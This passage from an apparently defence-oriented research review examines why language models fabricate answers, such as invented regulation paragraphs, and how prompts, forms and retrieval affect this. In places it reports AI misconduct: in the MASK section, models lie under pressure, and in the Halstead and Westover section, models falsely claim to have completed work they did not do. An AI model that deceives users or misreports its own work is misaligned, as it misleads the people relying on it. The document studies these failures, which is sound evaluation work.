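*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no record of him. The tracing suggests that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in any chat. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default and allow the model to answer. An unfamiliar name doesn't, so the model apologises instead. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some attempts chess.

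They then used the mechanism to explain a fabrication they had not induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Karpathy's name is familiar, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. When asked the same question about Joshua Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any suppression.

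The Karpathy error is the closest parallel to the fuel waiver. If the officer names a well-known regulation, its title might suppress the model's default refusal even though the paragraph does not exist. This is conjecture, because neither team tested regulations. But it gives testers a reason to ask about missing paragraphs in well-known regulations as well as obscure ones, since the model might abstain when the title is obscure.

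Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They trace the steps in a simplified copy of the model and then check them in the original. Some checks failed; for example, strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan. Most interventions had to be very strong to have any effect.

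*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that models encode whether a question is answerable even while they hallucinate an answer to it. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, not whether the answer is true. The Karpathy error fits the sceptical view well, since the features tracked how familiar the name was, not whether the paper was his. A familiarity signal would help with unheard-of names but much less with false details about famous ones.

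*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, to tell whether a model was continuing a calculation from corrupted input. The probe could detect errors that the model's stated confidence missed. On the task studied, stated confidence was effectively a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible, rather than a graded assessment of the steps behind it. The paper adds that being able to read a model's state does not guarantee being able to predict its behaviour. A probe might show that the chatbot's activations are typical of a missing paragraph, but a tester would still not know whether the chatbot would abstain.

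### Wrong answers when the right one is available

Some errors occur on questions that the model can answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected general-knowledge questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions in two slightly different settings and collected the wrong answers. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob answers test questions from his cleverer friend Alice, in a prompt with a few deliberate spelling mistakes.

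To find out how many of these errors were confident, they measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for certainty at the value that best separated right from wrong answers. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors counted as certain. For the base version of Mistral 7B with the child's request, about a fifth of the errors had a probability above 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth had a probability of 0.9 or more. This matches OpenAI's finding that later training made GPT-4 less well calibrated.

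Chance does not easily explain these errors, because the same questions tended to cause them in both settings. For Llama 3.1 8B on one question set, 27 per cent of the confident errors from either setting appeared in both, compared with less than 4 per cent for random selections of its errors. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was about as certain when wrong as the 9-billion-parameter version. Methods that abstain when certainty is low therefore miss a notable share of these errors.

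The Alice and Bob results are harder to interpret because the prompt states that guessing is better than leaving a blank and that Bob only needs to pass, so a model that answers wrongly might be playing a mediocre student. The child's request contains no such instruction and also produced confident errors, so it is the better evidence. All the models were open and fairly small.

Larger models appear to have plenty of unused knowledge too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million responses from 13 models and distinguished facts a model had never stored from facts it had stored but failed to recall. It found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts tested, and that recall failures caused many errors previously attributed to missing knowledge. Letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial share of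 these errors. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also concerns cases where a model hallucinates an answer even though the right one can be decoded from the model.

When a model has many recall failures, the share of questions it cannot answer (u) depends on how long it reasons as well as on the wording, so a tester should measure u under the conditions of use. Recall failures also limit what disagreement and probes can do, because a model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer even when it has stored the right one. But the 95 per cent figure applies only to the facts in one benchmark, and an older model cannot have stored last month's revision of an Army regulation. In the waiver example, the model would have to recall that something is absent, which none of these experiments tested.

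### Statements that contradict a model's other answers

*The MASK Benchmark*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, presents a test designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. The paper argues that many supposed tests of honesty reward a model for knowing more. Each of the test's roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. Evaluators first give the model a "pressure prompt", a situation such as writing a press release in which a false statement would serve some purpose. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions.

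If the neutral answers agree, the evaluators treat them as the model's belief. They score accuracy by comparing this belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing it with what the model says under pressure. A model can therefore be inaccurate but honest, if it repeats its own mistake under pressure, or accurate but dishonest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure prompt. One of them, "fabricated statistics", tests whether a model invents or manipulates figures, which is the closest of the six to inventing a paragraph number.

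Of 30 models tested in early 2025, none was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of examples. Among ten well-known models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. In many of the remaining examples, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

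The scoring may account for part of that second figure. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evaded every question would score perfectly. The benchmark also doesn't count a model as lying when its answers are inconsistent. Larger models give consistent answers more often, so more of their answers can be counted as lies.

Two checks support the method, though neither is perfect. Human labels for 150 examples agreed with the automated result 86.4 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, out of its role, whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of the cases they compared. Their definition of lying requires an intention to deceive, which they wrote into the situations instead of testing for it.

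In the fuel waiver case, this method would catch a chatbot that denies the paragraph's existence when asked neutrally but cites it in a draft memo. It would miss the original fabrication if the chatbot gave a different number each time, because a model with no consistent answer has no belief to contradict. It would also miss a chatbot that cited the same false number in every reply, which the benchmark would score as honest but inaccurate. *The MASK Benchmark* measures something different from the fabrication rate, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

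### The dispute over mental words

Some philosophers think that words such as "belief", "honesty" and "knowing", which normally describe people, attribute too much to a program that predicts text. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, also object to "hallucination", because it suggests a failed attempt to perceive the truth. They take "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for its truth. In their view, a chatbot's true and false statements come from the same process, which is aimed at producing convincing text.

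This describes pretraining well, and it explains why an invented paragraph number reads just like a real one. The discovery of known-name features does not refute it, because a model's output could depend on how familiar a name is without any concern for truth.

Other researchers use the same words in a functional sense. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) defines a model's self-knowledge as its ability to recognise what it does and doesn't know, which a tester can check by seeing whether it abstains. *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges the debate about belief and, for its measurements, defines a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure. Lindsey and colleagues put "metacognitive" in quotation marks when they write about circuits that limit what the model answers, while *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses "metacognition"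 without quotation marks in its title. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the awareness they found may not extend beyond recalling facts to other kinds of self-knowledge.

Functional language is justified when it predicts something a plainer description would miss. "The model has a sign that it lacks the answer" is justified because the sign predicts errors and, in some models, altering it changes whether the model abstains. Semantic entropy shows that a model's behaviour differs between guesses and remembered facts, which someone told only that chatbots are indifferent to truth might not expect. "The model lied to the officer" is harder to justify. It predicts that the model would answer differently if asked neutrally, and a tester who has not asked neutrally has no evidence of that.

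The opposite mistake is to tell users that a chatbot "knows what it doesn't know". Farquhar and colleagues play on that phrase, writing that models "just don't know they know what they don't know". An officer could easily take the shorter version to mean that the chatbot will warn them when it is unsure.

### What a tester can see from outside

Most defence testers will have only a system's answers, and may have some control over its settings. With this access, they can detect three of the four routes when those routes leave traces in the answers. The table shows how they apply to the missing paragraph.

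| Route to the false number | What answers alone can show | What internal access could add |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of uncertainty | The same number every time, which could also mean a hidden sign | Whether activations differ from those for real paragraphs |
| A sign that does not reach the answer | Different numbers on repeated attempts, each stated confidently | Signs on questions where repeated answers agree |
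| Right answer available but not given | "There is no such paragraph" in reply to other wordings | Stored information that no wording has yet brought out |
| Contradiction with other reports | Consistent neutral denials, then a citation in a task | Whether the features behind the denial stay active during the task |

The test takes modest effort. Ten attempts at each of 300 questions make 3,000 answers, and a second model can group them if someone checks a sample. The main pitfall is testing with too little randomness in the chatbot's choice of words. Farquhar and colleagues left the setting that controls this fairly high, but many organisations turn it down to make a chatbot more predictable. At a very low setting, the chatbot may cite the same invented paragraph number ten times, even though other numbers were nearly as probable. A test team should therefore run the repeated questions at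 a higher setting as well as the one used in service.

A model's answers alone cannot show why it gives the same false number across all settings and wordings. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its tracing work, which is that talking to a model can reveal only so much. The cause may not matter when deciding whether to accept a system, since the chatbot fabricates either way, but it matters to whoever has to fix the system. Outside teams can look for a hidden sign of uncertainty in openly available models such as Gemma and Llama, but only the supplier can do so in most commercial models.

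It is still unclear how much such access is worth, and *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) takes that question as its title. A supplier might offer a probe as a built-in warning for fabrications, but *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains how one could fail. A probe learns from examples labelled right or wrong, and if the model has memorised the examples or can answer them all easily, the probe's training includes no examples of uncertainty. A probe trained on well-known regulations might therefore give no warning when the officer asks about a paragraph that does not exist. A buyer should ask which questions the supplier used to train the probe and how many of them the model got wrong.

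## How questions, pressure and task design change fabrication

Unlike models A and B in the earlier example, real models do not have a fixed fabrication rate. GPT-5-mini, for instance, guessed far more often when Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit. Few officers would give that instruction, but an officer can get a similar effect from an ordinary request by assuming something false, sounding very sure, demanding a short reply or leaving no space for "unknown".

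The experiments on these conditions used civilian material such as general knowledge, support tickets and data-protection law, so the links drawn here to staff work are inferences. Some experiments measure the fabrication rate directly, using questions that have no answer. Others start with questions the model answers correctly and measure how often the situation leads it to a wrong answer.

### Questions with a false premise

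An officer who asks which paragraph governs a fuel waiver assumes that there is one. *PhantomBench* tests how such assumptions affect hallucination. The researchers made more than 60,000 plausible terms and names by recombining parts of real ones (for example, "entermolecule chemistry"), and discarded any that appeared in a very large collection of text. Some questions ask whether a term exists, such as "Does the term 'X' actually exist?" Others assume that it does, such as "What does 'X' mean?" Any reply that does not abstain counts as a hallucination. Across six widely used open models, the hallucination rate was 16.2 per cent when the question asked whether the term existed and 33.4 per cent when it asked what the term meant.

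The averages combine very different hallucination rates. The table gives the rates for two smaller sets, one of general terms and one of names of particular events, works and places.

| Model | Term: does it exist? | Term: what does it mean? | Name: does it exist? | Name: what does it refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 29.3% | 28.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 61.5% |
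| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |

A numbered paragraph is a particular thing, so the columns for names are probably the better guide to the waiver. An officer using GPT-OSS-20B would gain a great deal by first asking whether the regulation has such a paragraph. With Gemini 2.5 Pro the same precaution might achieve nothing. (Some of the invented names are rather vague, which may have made a "yes" easier to give.)

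Newer models have improved on part of this problem. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports tests by Giskard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were better than other models at correcting a false claim when it was stated explicitly. They had no statistical advantage when the claim was embedded in a leading question, as it is in the officer's.

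A small model that runs on the user's own device can do much worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested one such model on 110 false-premise questions. It fabricated an answer to 69.1 per cent of them and abstained on the rest. A comparable Gemma model's fabrication rate was 42.7 percentage points lower. The on-device model refused only 0.7 per cent of 150 answerable questions. A unit working without a network might have to rely on a model of this size.

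Other researchers found almost no effect. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models gave 5,760 replies to questions about facts that their prompts never stated, and none invented a specific answer. The models agreed with a false premise in at most 8.3 per cent of replies (5 of 60) for any combination of model, format and length. These models had a text to consult, whereas those in *PhantomBench* answered from memory, which may account for some of the difference. The result is a reason not to treat a high rate from one kind of test as a property of all language models.

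### Users who insist

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. In *Phare*, the first version of Giskard's tests, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models that are now old. They asked each model about false or controversial claims and varied only how sure the user sounded. The tentative version began "Could it be true that", and the most confident one "I firmly believe that". The user's confidence had a statistically significant effect on 10 of the models, lowering their success in rejecting the claims by up to 15 per cent. The other seven, including the three Claude models and Llama 4 Maverick, showed no significant effect.

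More recent models still defer to users, but also to other sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro questions that each model had answered correctly. They added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option and varied its supposed source. The models followed a user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed an apparent expert, a reference work or a lookup tool far more often than either. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of past accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

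The researchers then told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the reply. The models' deference changed little, though it should have dropped if they had mainly been seeking the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model gives an assertion in the prompt more weight than its support justifies, whoever makes it.

The experiment suggests that "the legal office says paragraph 4-12 covers this" could mislead a chatbot more than the officer's own guess would, because it sounds like better evidence, though the experiment did not test rank. Giving reasons for a wrong suggestion can have a similar effect. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability problems, each with a justification. When the justification was a wrong answer that another model had produced, average performance fell by 34 per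 cent. With the other two kinds of justification, it fell by 11 and 7 per cent. A staff officer who pastes one chatbot's draft into another for checking may be supplying this kind of misleading argument.

Expressing doubt alone does not fix fabrication. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges with no new information made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to repair wrong ones. An officer who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" may therefore get it to retract a real paragraph, and probably won't get it to correct an invented one.

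### Short answers and single recommendations

Le Jeune and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user types. They compared neutral instructions with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". Many of the questions came from satirical news stories. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, and a model answered Italy and described a secret agreement between the two governments. Asking for brevity significantly affected 11 of the 17 models and lowered their resistance to such misinformation by up to 20 per cent.

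The researchers suggest that a short reply leaves no room for the explanation needed to reject a false claim. This is plausible for a satirical story, which takes a sentence or two to explain. It is less convincing for the fuel waiver, where the correct answer, "There is no such paragraph", is as short as the fabricated one. The effect on an officer's question could therefore be smaller than 20 per cent, but only a test on such questions would show whether it is.

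Deadlines give staffs a reason to ask for one-line answers, and an operator may ask for them to save money, using a system prompt that users never see. Asking for a single recommendation may do similar harm, because it discourages the model from replying that the evidence does not favour any option. *Phare* did not test that request, and the GPT-5-mini result is only indirectly comparable because it concerned the penalty for errors.

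### Forms with no space for "unknown"

Software often requires a model to fill in named fields, usually in JSON, a format other programs can read. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models social-media posts with their like and reply counts but not the text of the replies, then asked about the public's reaction in three ways. The model could answer in prose, fill in a form that accepted "insufficient evidence", or fill in a form that required a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative reaction. Any concrete claim about the reaction was a fabrication. The table gives the fabrication rates for six of the models, with 40 trials in most cells.

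| Model | Prose | Form with "insufficient evidence" | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 showed the largest effect in any of these experiments, going from one fabrication in 40 trials to 40 in 40 with the same post. Usman's broader claim that the form causes hallucination fits the other models less well. Eight of his nine open models already fabricated in at least 82 per cent of prose answers, which left little room for the form to increase the rate. Haiku fabricated nothing under the strictest form because it refused every time and wrote an explanation instead. The study has one author and uses invented posts, and a second language model graded the prose.

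Military reports often have fixed formats. A daily return that makes staff rate a unit's morale as high, medium or low, with no box for "not known", has the same design as Usman's third form.

A form can also require more items than a document contains. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open models on 558 real documents, including emails, meeting records and medical case reports, after counting the true items in each. They registered their plan before the main run, which makes the results more reliable than most in this field. For documents with fewer items than the minimum, 55.4 per cent of lists were too long when the form stated that minimum, compared with 34.5 per cent when it did not. Stating a maximum had hardly any effect.

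In one case, an email contained a single request and the form asked for at least three. Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, the sentence after it and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". Every word was in the email, but two of the three entries were not requests. Most of the padding was of this kind, and about half of the added entries would pass an automatic check for whether each entry appears in the source. If an after-action report requires three lessons from an exercise that produced one, a model might well add two sentences copied from the narrative. The main gap is that the researchers tested no closed commercial models. In Usman's work, GPT-5.5 padded a list with a minimum length in only 3 of 20 trials.

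### Long exchanges

A long conversation gives the user more chances to repeat a mistake. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they answered correctly even after the researchers swapped the options, and measured how often a user's wrong opinion changed the answer. In all three models, opinions pressed over several rounds changed the answer more often than opinions stated once. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) cites other work in which models accept a user's error and then compound it in later turns.

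The evidence on length comes from documents rather than conversations, and it conflicts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked models about things that were not in the text they were given. With 32,000 tokens of text, roughly 24,000 words, 7 of 35 models fabricated less than 10 per cent of the time at their best settings. With 128,000 tokens, 5 of 26 did, and with 200,000 none did. Most models became worse as the text grew longer, though a few improved. But in *Prompt Design at Scale*, the models invented no absent facts at any length. They refused to answer much more often as the text approached the maximum length they could handle, so an overloaded model can also become less useful without inventing anything.

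Starting a new chat for a new question is sensible advice even though the evidence is divided, because it takes an officer very little effort and removes both the accumulated text and any earlier mistake.

### Agents with missing tools or files

An agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by searching a database or placing an order. It must supply the details that the software needs. Le Jeune and colleagues gave models such tasks and removed a necessary detail from some requests. This reduced accuracy more than adding a detail or requiring a conversion did, because models tended to invent the missing value when they should not have called the software at all. In December 2025 Berenstein reported that most developers' newer models had made little or no progress on tool use, except for Google's Gemini models, which had improved from a low starting point. In a supply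 system, the invented value could be a stock number, and the officer might see only a confirmation that the order had gone through.

Usman's second experiment resembles the situation of an agent that has to report on a missing file. He used 20 customer-support tickets, each with a note that nobody had transcribed the call. GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing in prose or when the form allowed "insufficient evidence", but it fabricated in every trial with required fields. The fabrication was mostly in one field, where the model had to choose the customer's sentiment from a list and typically chose "frustrated". In the field for a quotation, which accepted any text, it wrote that no quote was available.

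The ticket's high priority and three previous contacts gave some support for guessing "frustrated". But the guess appeared on the form as an observation, and readers of the report could not tell that it was a guess. An agent that must report a check as "passed" or "failed" would have the same problem if it could not open the file.

The three Claude models fabricated nothing on these tickets. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus returned a small form of its own that gave the status as insufficient data, which software could at least read. With the transcript restored, all four models completed every field correctly. Sonnet's results are a reason not to generalise from one task to another, since it fabricated a crowd's opinion in 90 per cent of trials but never a customer's.

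There is less evidence about models that claim to have done work they have not done, such as a chatbot that tells an officer it searched a regulation when it did not. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, for the result of a program and insisted that it carry out every step exactly as written. They report that models given tasks beyond their ability sometimes claim to have completed them, and that the intermediate reasoning often reveals intentional deception. Their examples show that this happens, but not how often, and they propose other explanations to test.

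### Training users and inviting abstention

Some of these problems are faults in prompting, and an army should address them by training its people to ask better questions. Users can ask whether a paragraph exists before asking what it says, keep their own guesses out of the question and allow a longer answer. But the officer in the example needs to ask the question because they do not know that its premise is false. Users also cannot change a system prompt they never see or a form that someone else designed.

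Instructions can greatly reduce fabrication when models answer in prose. In an earlier version of Usman's task, directly telling models not to infer sentiment, and to say when there was no reaction data, cut fabrication from 39 to 4 per cent. When models had to fill in required fields, the same instruction made no difference to four of six, including GPT-5.5, but it stopped Phi-4 from fabricating at all. Usman ran only 10 trials per model in this part, enough to detect an effect as large as Phi-4's but not a modest one.

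Giving models an explicit alternative to fabricating also has mixed results. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) is the nearest civilian parallel to the fuel waiver. It asked models for articles of Saudi and European data-protection law, in Arabic and English, with some questions about articles that did not exist. Every prompt allowed the model to reply "no such article" or "unsure". GPT-OSS-120B was right 60 per cent of the time but still fabricated in 24 per cent of its answers, a figure that counts real but wrong articles as well as invented ones. Because every prompt offered these replies, the study did not measure how much worse the model would have done without them.

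Barali and Paudel made that comparison. When software forced the model to meet the minimum, 90.1 per cent of lists contained padding. Allowing the model to write "N/A" reduced this to 51.0 per cent. Where the minimum was only stated, telling the model that if there were fewer items it should list all of them removed the effect on average, but the models then missed more of the true items. A common repair, in which software rejects a short list and sends it back with the error message, raised the share of padded lists from Qwen3.5-9B from 10 to 69 per cent.

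Instructions against sycophancy have a similar drawback, since they can also make models resist correct information. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers when half of the suggestions were right and half were wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus still adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet. Prompts that told models not to defer to the user also made them less willing to accept a reliable source, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models). If a chatbot had been given such a prompt, an officer who had found the right paragraph could have trouble persuading it to use that paragraph.

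Caution can spread to ordinary questions too. In *PhantomBench*, the models that abstained most often on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones. This drawback is not inevitable, however. GPT-5.5 fabricated nothing in either of Usman's experiments when the form accepted "insufficient evidence", and it never broke the format. A form's designer can add that option in about one line. Most of the open models hardly used it, even when the software offered it in every relevant field. An office that relies on one of those models would do better to have the software check whether the source file exists before asking the model to describe it.

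## What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval is the obvious remedy for the officer's chatbot. A model with the right document in its prompt has less need to guess, and a new edition of a regulation can go into the system the day it appears, with no further training.

Retrieval can greatly reduce the share of questions a model cannot answer, but the evidence conflicts on whether it changes what the model does when it still cannot answer.

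### How a retrieval system answers

The software splits each document into passages, typically of a few hundred words, and builds an index of them. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. For a semantic index, a second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software ranks the passages by how well they match it and puts the best few in the prompt, often with an instruction to answer only from them. The language model then writes an answer, usually with citations.

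*SALUTE* (2026), a project that adapts language models to defence, describes one such pipeline, which uses retrieval to generate roughly 92,000 training examples from military doctrine. For each question, a keyword search and a semantic search each return 20 passages. The software combines the two sets of scores with equal weight, removes duplicates, keeps the best six passages and ranks those again. The model then receives the top three, the passage the question came from, and an instruction to avoid unsupported claims. Other defence researchers build retrieval into search tools. *Didact* (Bodhankar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one for finding defence capabilities.

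Each step can introduce errors. For example, splitting a regulation may separate a rule from its exceptions, and the search may then find only the rule.

### The fuel waiver with and without the right regulation

Suppose the regulation the officer names has no paragraph on fuel waivers, but a separate supply regulation covers them in paragraph 7-4. If the supply regulation is in the index, a search for "fuel waiver" should find that paragraph. The model can then correct the officer and cite the paragraph, even if the supply regulation wasn't in its training text.

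Now suppose nobody loaded the supply regulation. A simple search returns its best matches even if they are poor, so the model might receive a paragraph on fuel records, another on waivers for vehicle inspections and three more like them. Nothing in these passages shows that the answer is missing, because regulations do not list what they leave out. The model should reply that the passages do not settle the question. It may instead apply the vehicle waiver to fuel and give the officer an invented rule that cites a real paragraph.

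*ERA* (2026), which proposes a way to train models for retrieval, distinguishes four cases by whether the model knows the answer and whether the search found it. The model needs to abstain only when both fail, so if the search fails but the model knows the answer, *ERA* trains it to answer anyway. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a correct answer without supporting evidence as a flaw, and trains models to judge whether the evidence is sufficient before answering. This standard suits regulations better, since a paragraph number that a model learned in training may come from an old edition.

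### Scoring the passages and the answer

Charnetzki and Pomales list measures for testing retrieval systems but don't define them, so a test team has to choose its own definitions. An invented example shows how the usual definitions work and how much they can differ.

The supply regulation changed in January, but the index still holds the old edition. The officer asks how to get a fuel waiver approved. Under the old paragraph 7-4, a battalion commander could approve up to 500 gallons on a written request. The new edition keeps the paragraph number and the written request, but requires a brigade commander's approval and lowers the limit to 200 gallons. The software retrieves five passages, two of them about fuel waivers, and the model's answer repeats all four details of the old rule.

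| Measure | Usual definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Context precision | Share of retrieved passages that are relevant to the question | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Context recall | Share of the facts in the approved answer that the retrieved passages contain | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that the retrieved passages support | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Answer relevance | How far the answer addresses the question | 4 of 4 claims (100%) |
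| Answer correctness | How far the answer agrees with the approved answer | 2 of 4 claims (50%) |

The answer is completely faithful to its source, but it would send the officer to the wrong commander, possibly with a request for more than twice the permitted amount. The low context recall suggests that the index is the cause, but a tester can calculate that recall only with an approved answer based on the current regulation.

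Faithfulness is also a poor measure of abstention. A reply of "I can't find this" makes no claims about the regulation, so its score can't be calculated. If a team leaves such replies out of the average, a system that abstains when it should may score no better than one that never does.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Legal research resembles the officer's task because later decisions overrule earlier ones, much as new editions replace old regulations. By early 2024, companies were advertising legal tools that used retrieval to avoid or even eliminate hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 preregistered questions. They graded the answers by hand, counting a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. The outdated answer about 500 gallons would therefore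 count, even though it is perfectly faithful to the retrieved text.

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65 per cent of the questions and hallucinated on about 17 per cent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42 per cent and hallucinated on 33 per cent. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17 per cent, but was accurate on only about 20 per cent, because it gave incomplete responses to most questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were therefore hallucinations. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. The questions were deliberately hard and the products have since changed, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest.

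Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, apparently because it had retrieved a 1996 court decision on the subject. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case decided by another judge, possibly because the plaintiff was named William Luther. The link to the case worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the company's advertising could support.

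The tools handled most false premises better than this. Taken together, the systems were most accurate on the 22 questions that contained a mistaken view of the law, although for these questions the graders also accepted a refusal if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

Magesh and colleagues looked for the causes of hallucinations by comparing the answers with the documents behind them, and allowed more than one cause per error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 per cent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, such as reporting a party's argument as the court's decision, contributed to 61 per cent of Westlaw's, and a better search engine would not have prevented many of those.

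### Gains in current systems

Retrieval works very well when the index contains the answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) asked three commercial retrieval products the 1,000 short factual questions of SimpleQA Verified, three times each. They collected one web document per question and gave every product the same 1,000 documents. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.4 the questions without retrieval. The last column shows errors as a share of all responses that were not correct.

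| System | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, if not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no retrieval | 29% | 55% | 16% | 78% |
| OpenAI retrieval (GPT-5.4) | 95% | 2% | 3% | 37% |
| Gemini retrieval | 97% | 3% | 0.2% | 94% |
| CustomGPT.ai retrieval | 87% | 2% | 11% | 17% |

Errors fell from 55 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent, a reduction few safety measures achieve. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but they released their records for others to check, and their own product did not come first on their main score.

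*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* found a similar gain in medicine by comparing the same models with and without a German clinical guideline. Hallucination fell from 42 to 4 per cent, according to an automated judge. Accuracy improved mostly in the weaker models. In a pilot with 20 questions on a second guideline, hallucination fell from 40 to 4 per cent.

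Both tests favour retrieval because they used documents matched to the questions. A military office that loads its own files has no guarantee that they will match the questions its users ask.

### When the passages lack the answer

A passage can be highly relevant without answering the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which laboratory's room 404 the "Page Not Found" error was named after. An article on what the error means is relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

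*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the research behind that article, defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one. The old supply regulation would therefore count as sufficient. The researchers labelled 115 questions by hand and found the text insufficient for 52. Five models abstained on 50 to 73 per cent of those 52 questions and gave wrong answers to 15 to 40 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong on 3 per cent of the questions with sufficient text and 37 per cent of those without it.

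They also report that models abstained less once they had passages to read. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84 to 52 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 19 per cent, while GPT-4o's fell by only 3 points. A fall was warranted, because the questions were apparently about facts that change over time, which a model without documents has good reason not to answer, and most came with enough text to answer them. The fall is therefore weaker evidence of harm than it seems.

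Rashtchian and Juan give a more alarming comparison. The share of wrong answers from Google's Gemma model rose from 10 per cent without passages to 66 per cent with passages that had too little information to answer the question. But the first figure seems to cover all the questions and the second only those with insufficient passages, and those questions may have been harder.

For a fairer comparison, Joren and colleagues also gave a small Mistral model the same questions with and without passages. On one set, retrieval reduced wrong answers from 64 to 59 per cent of all questions, but raised them from 68 to 83 per cent of the responses that were not correct. On another set, wrong answers fell from 60 to 44 per cent of all questions and from 89 to 83 per cent of the responses that were not correct. Retrieval reduced errors on both sets, but it increased the model's tendency to guess on the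 first and reduced it slightly on the second.

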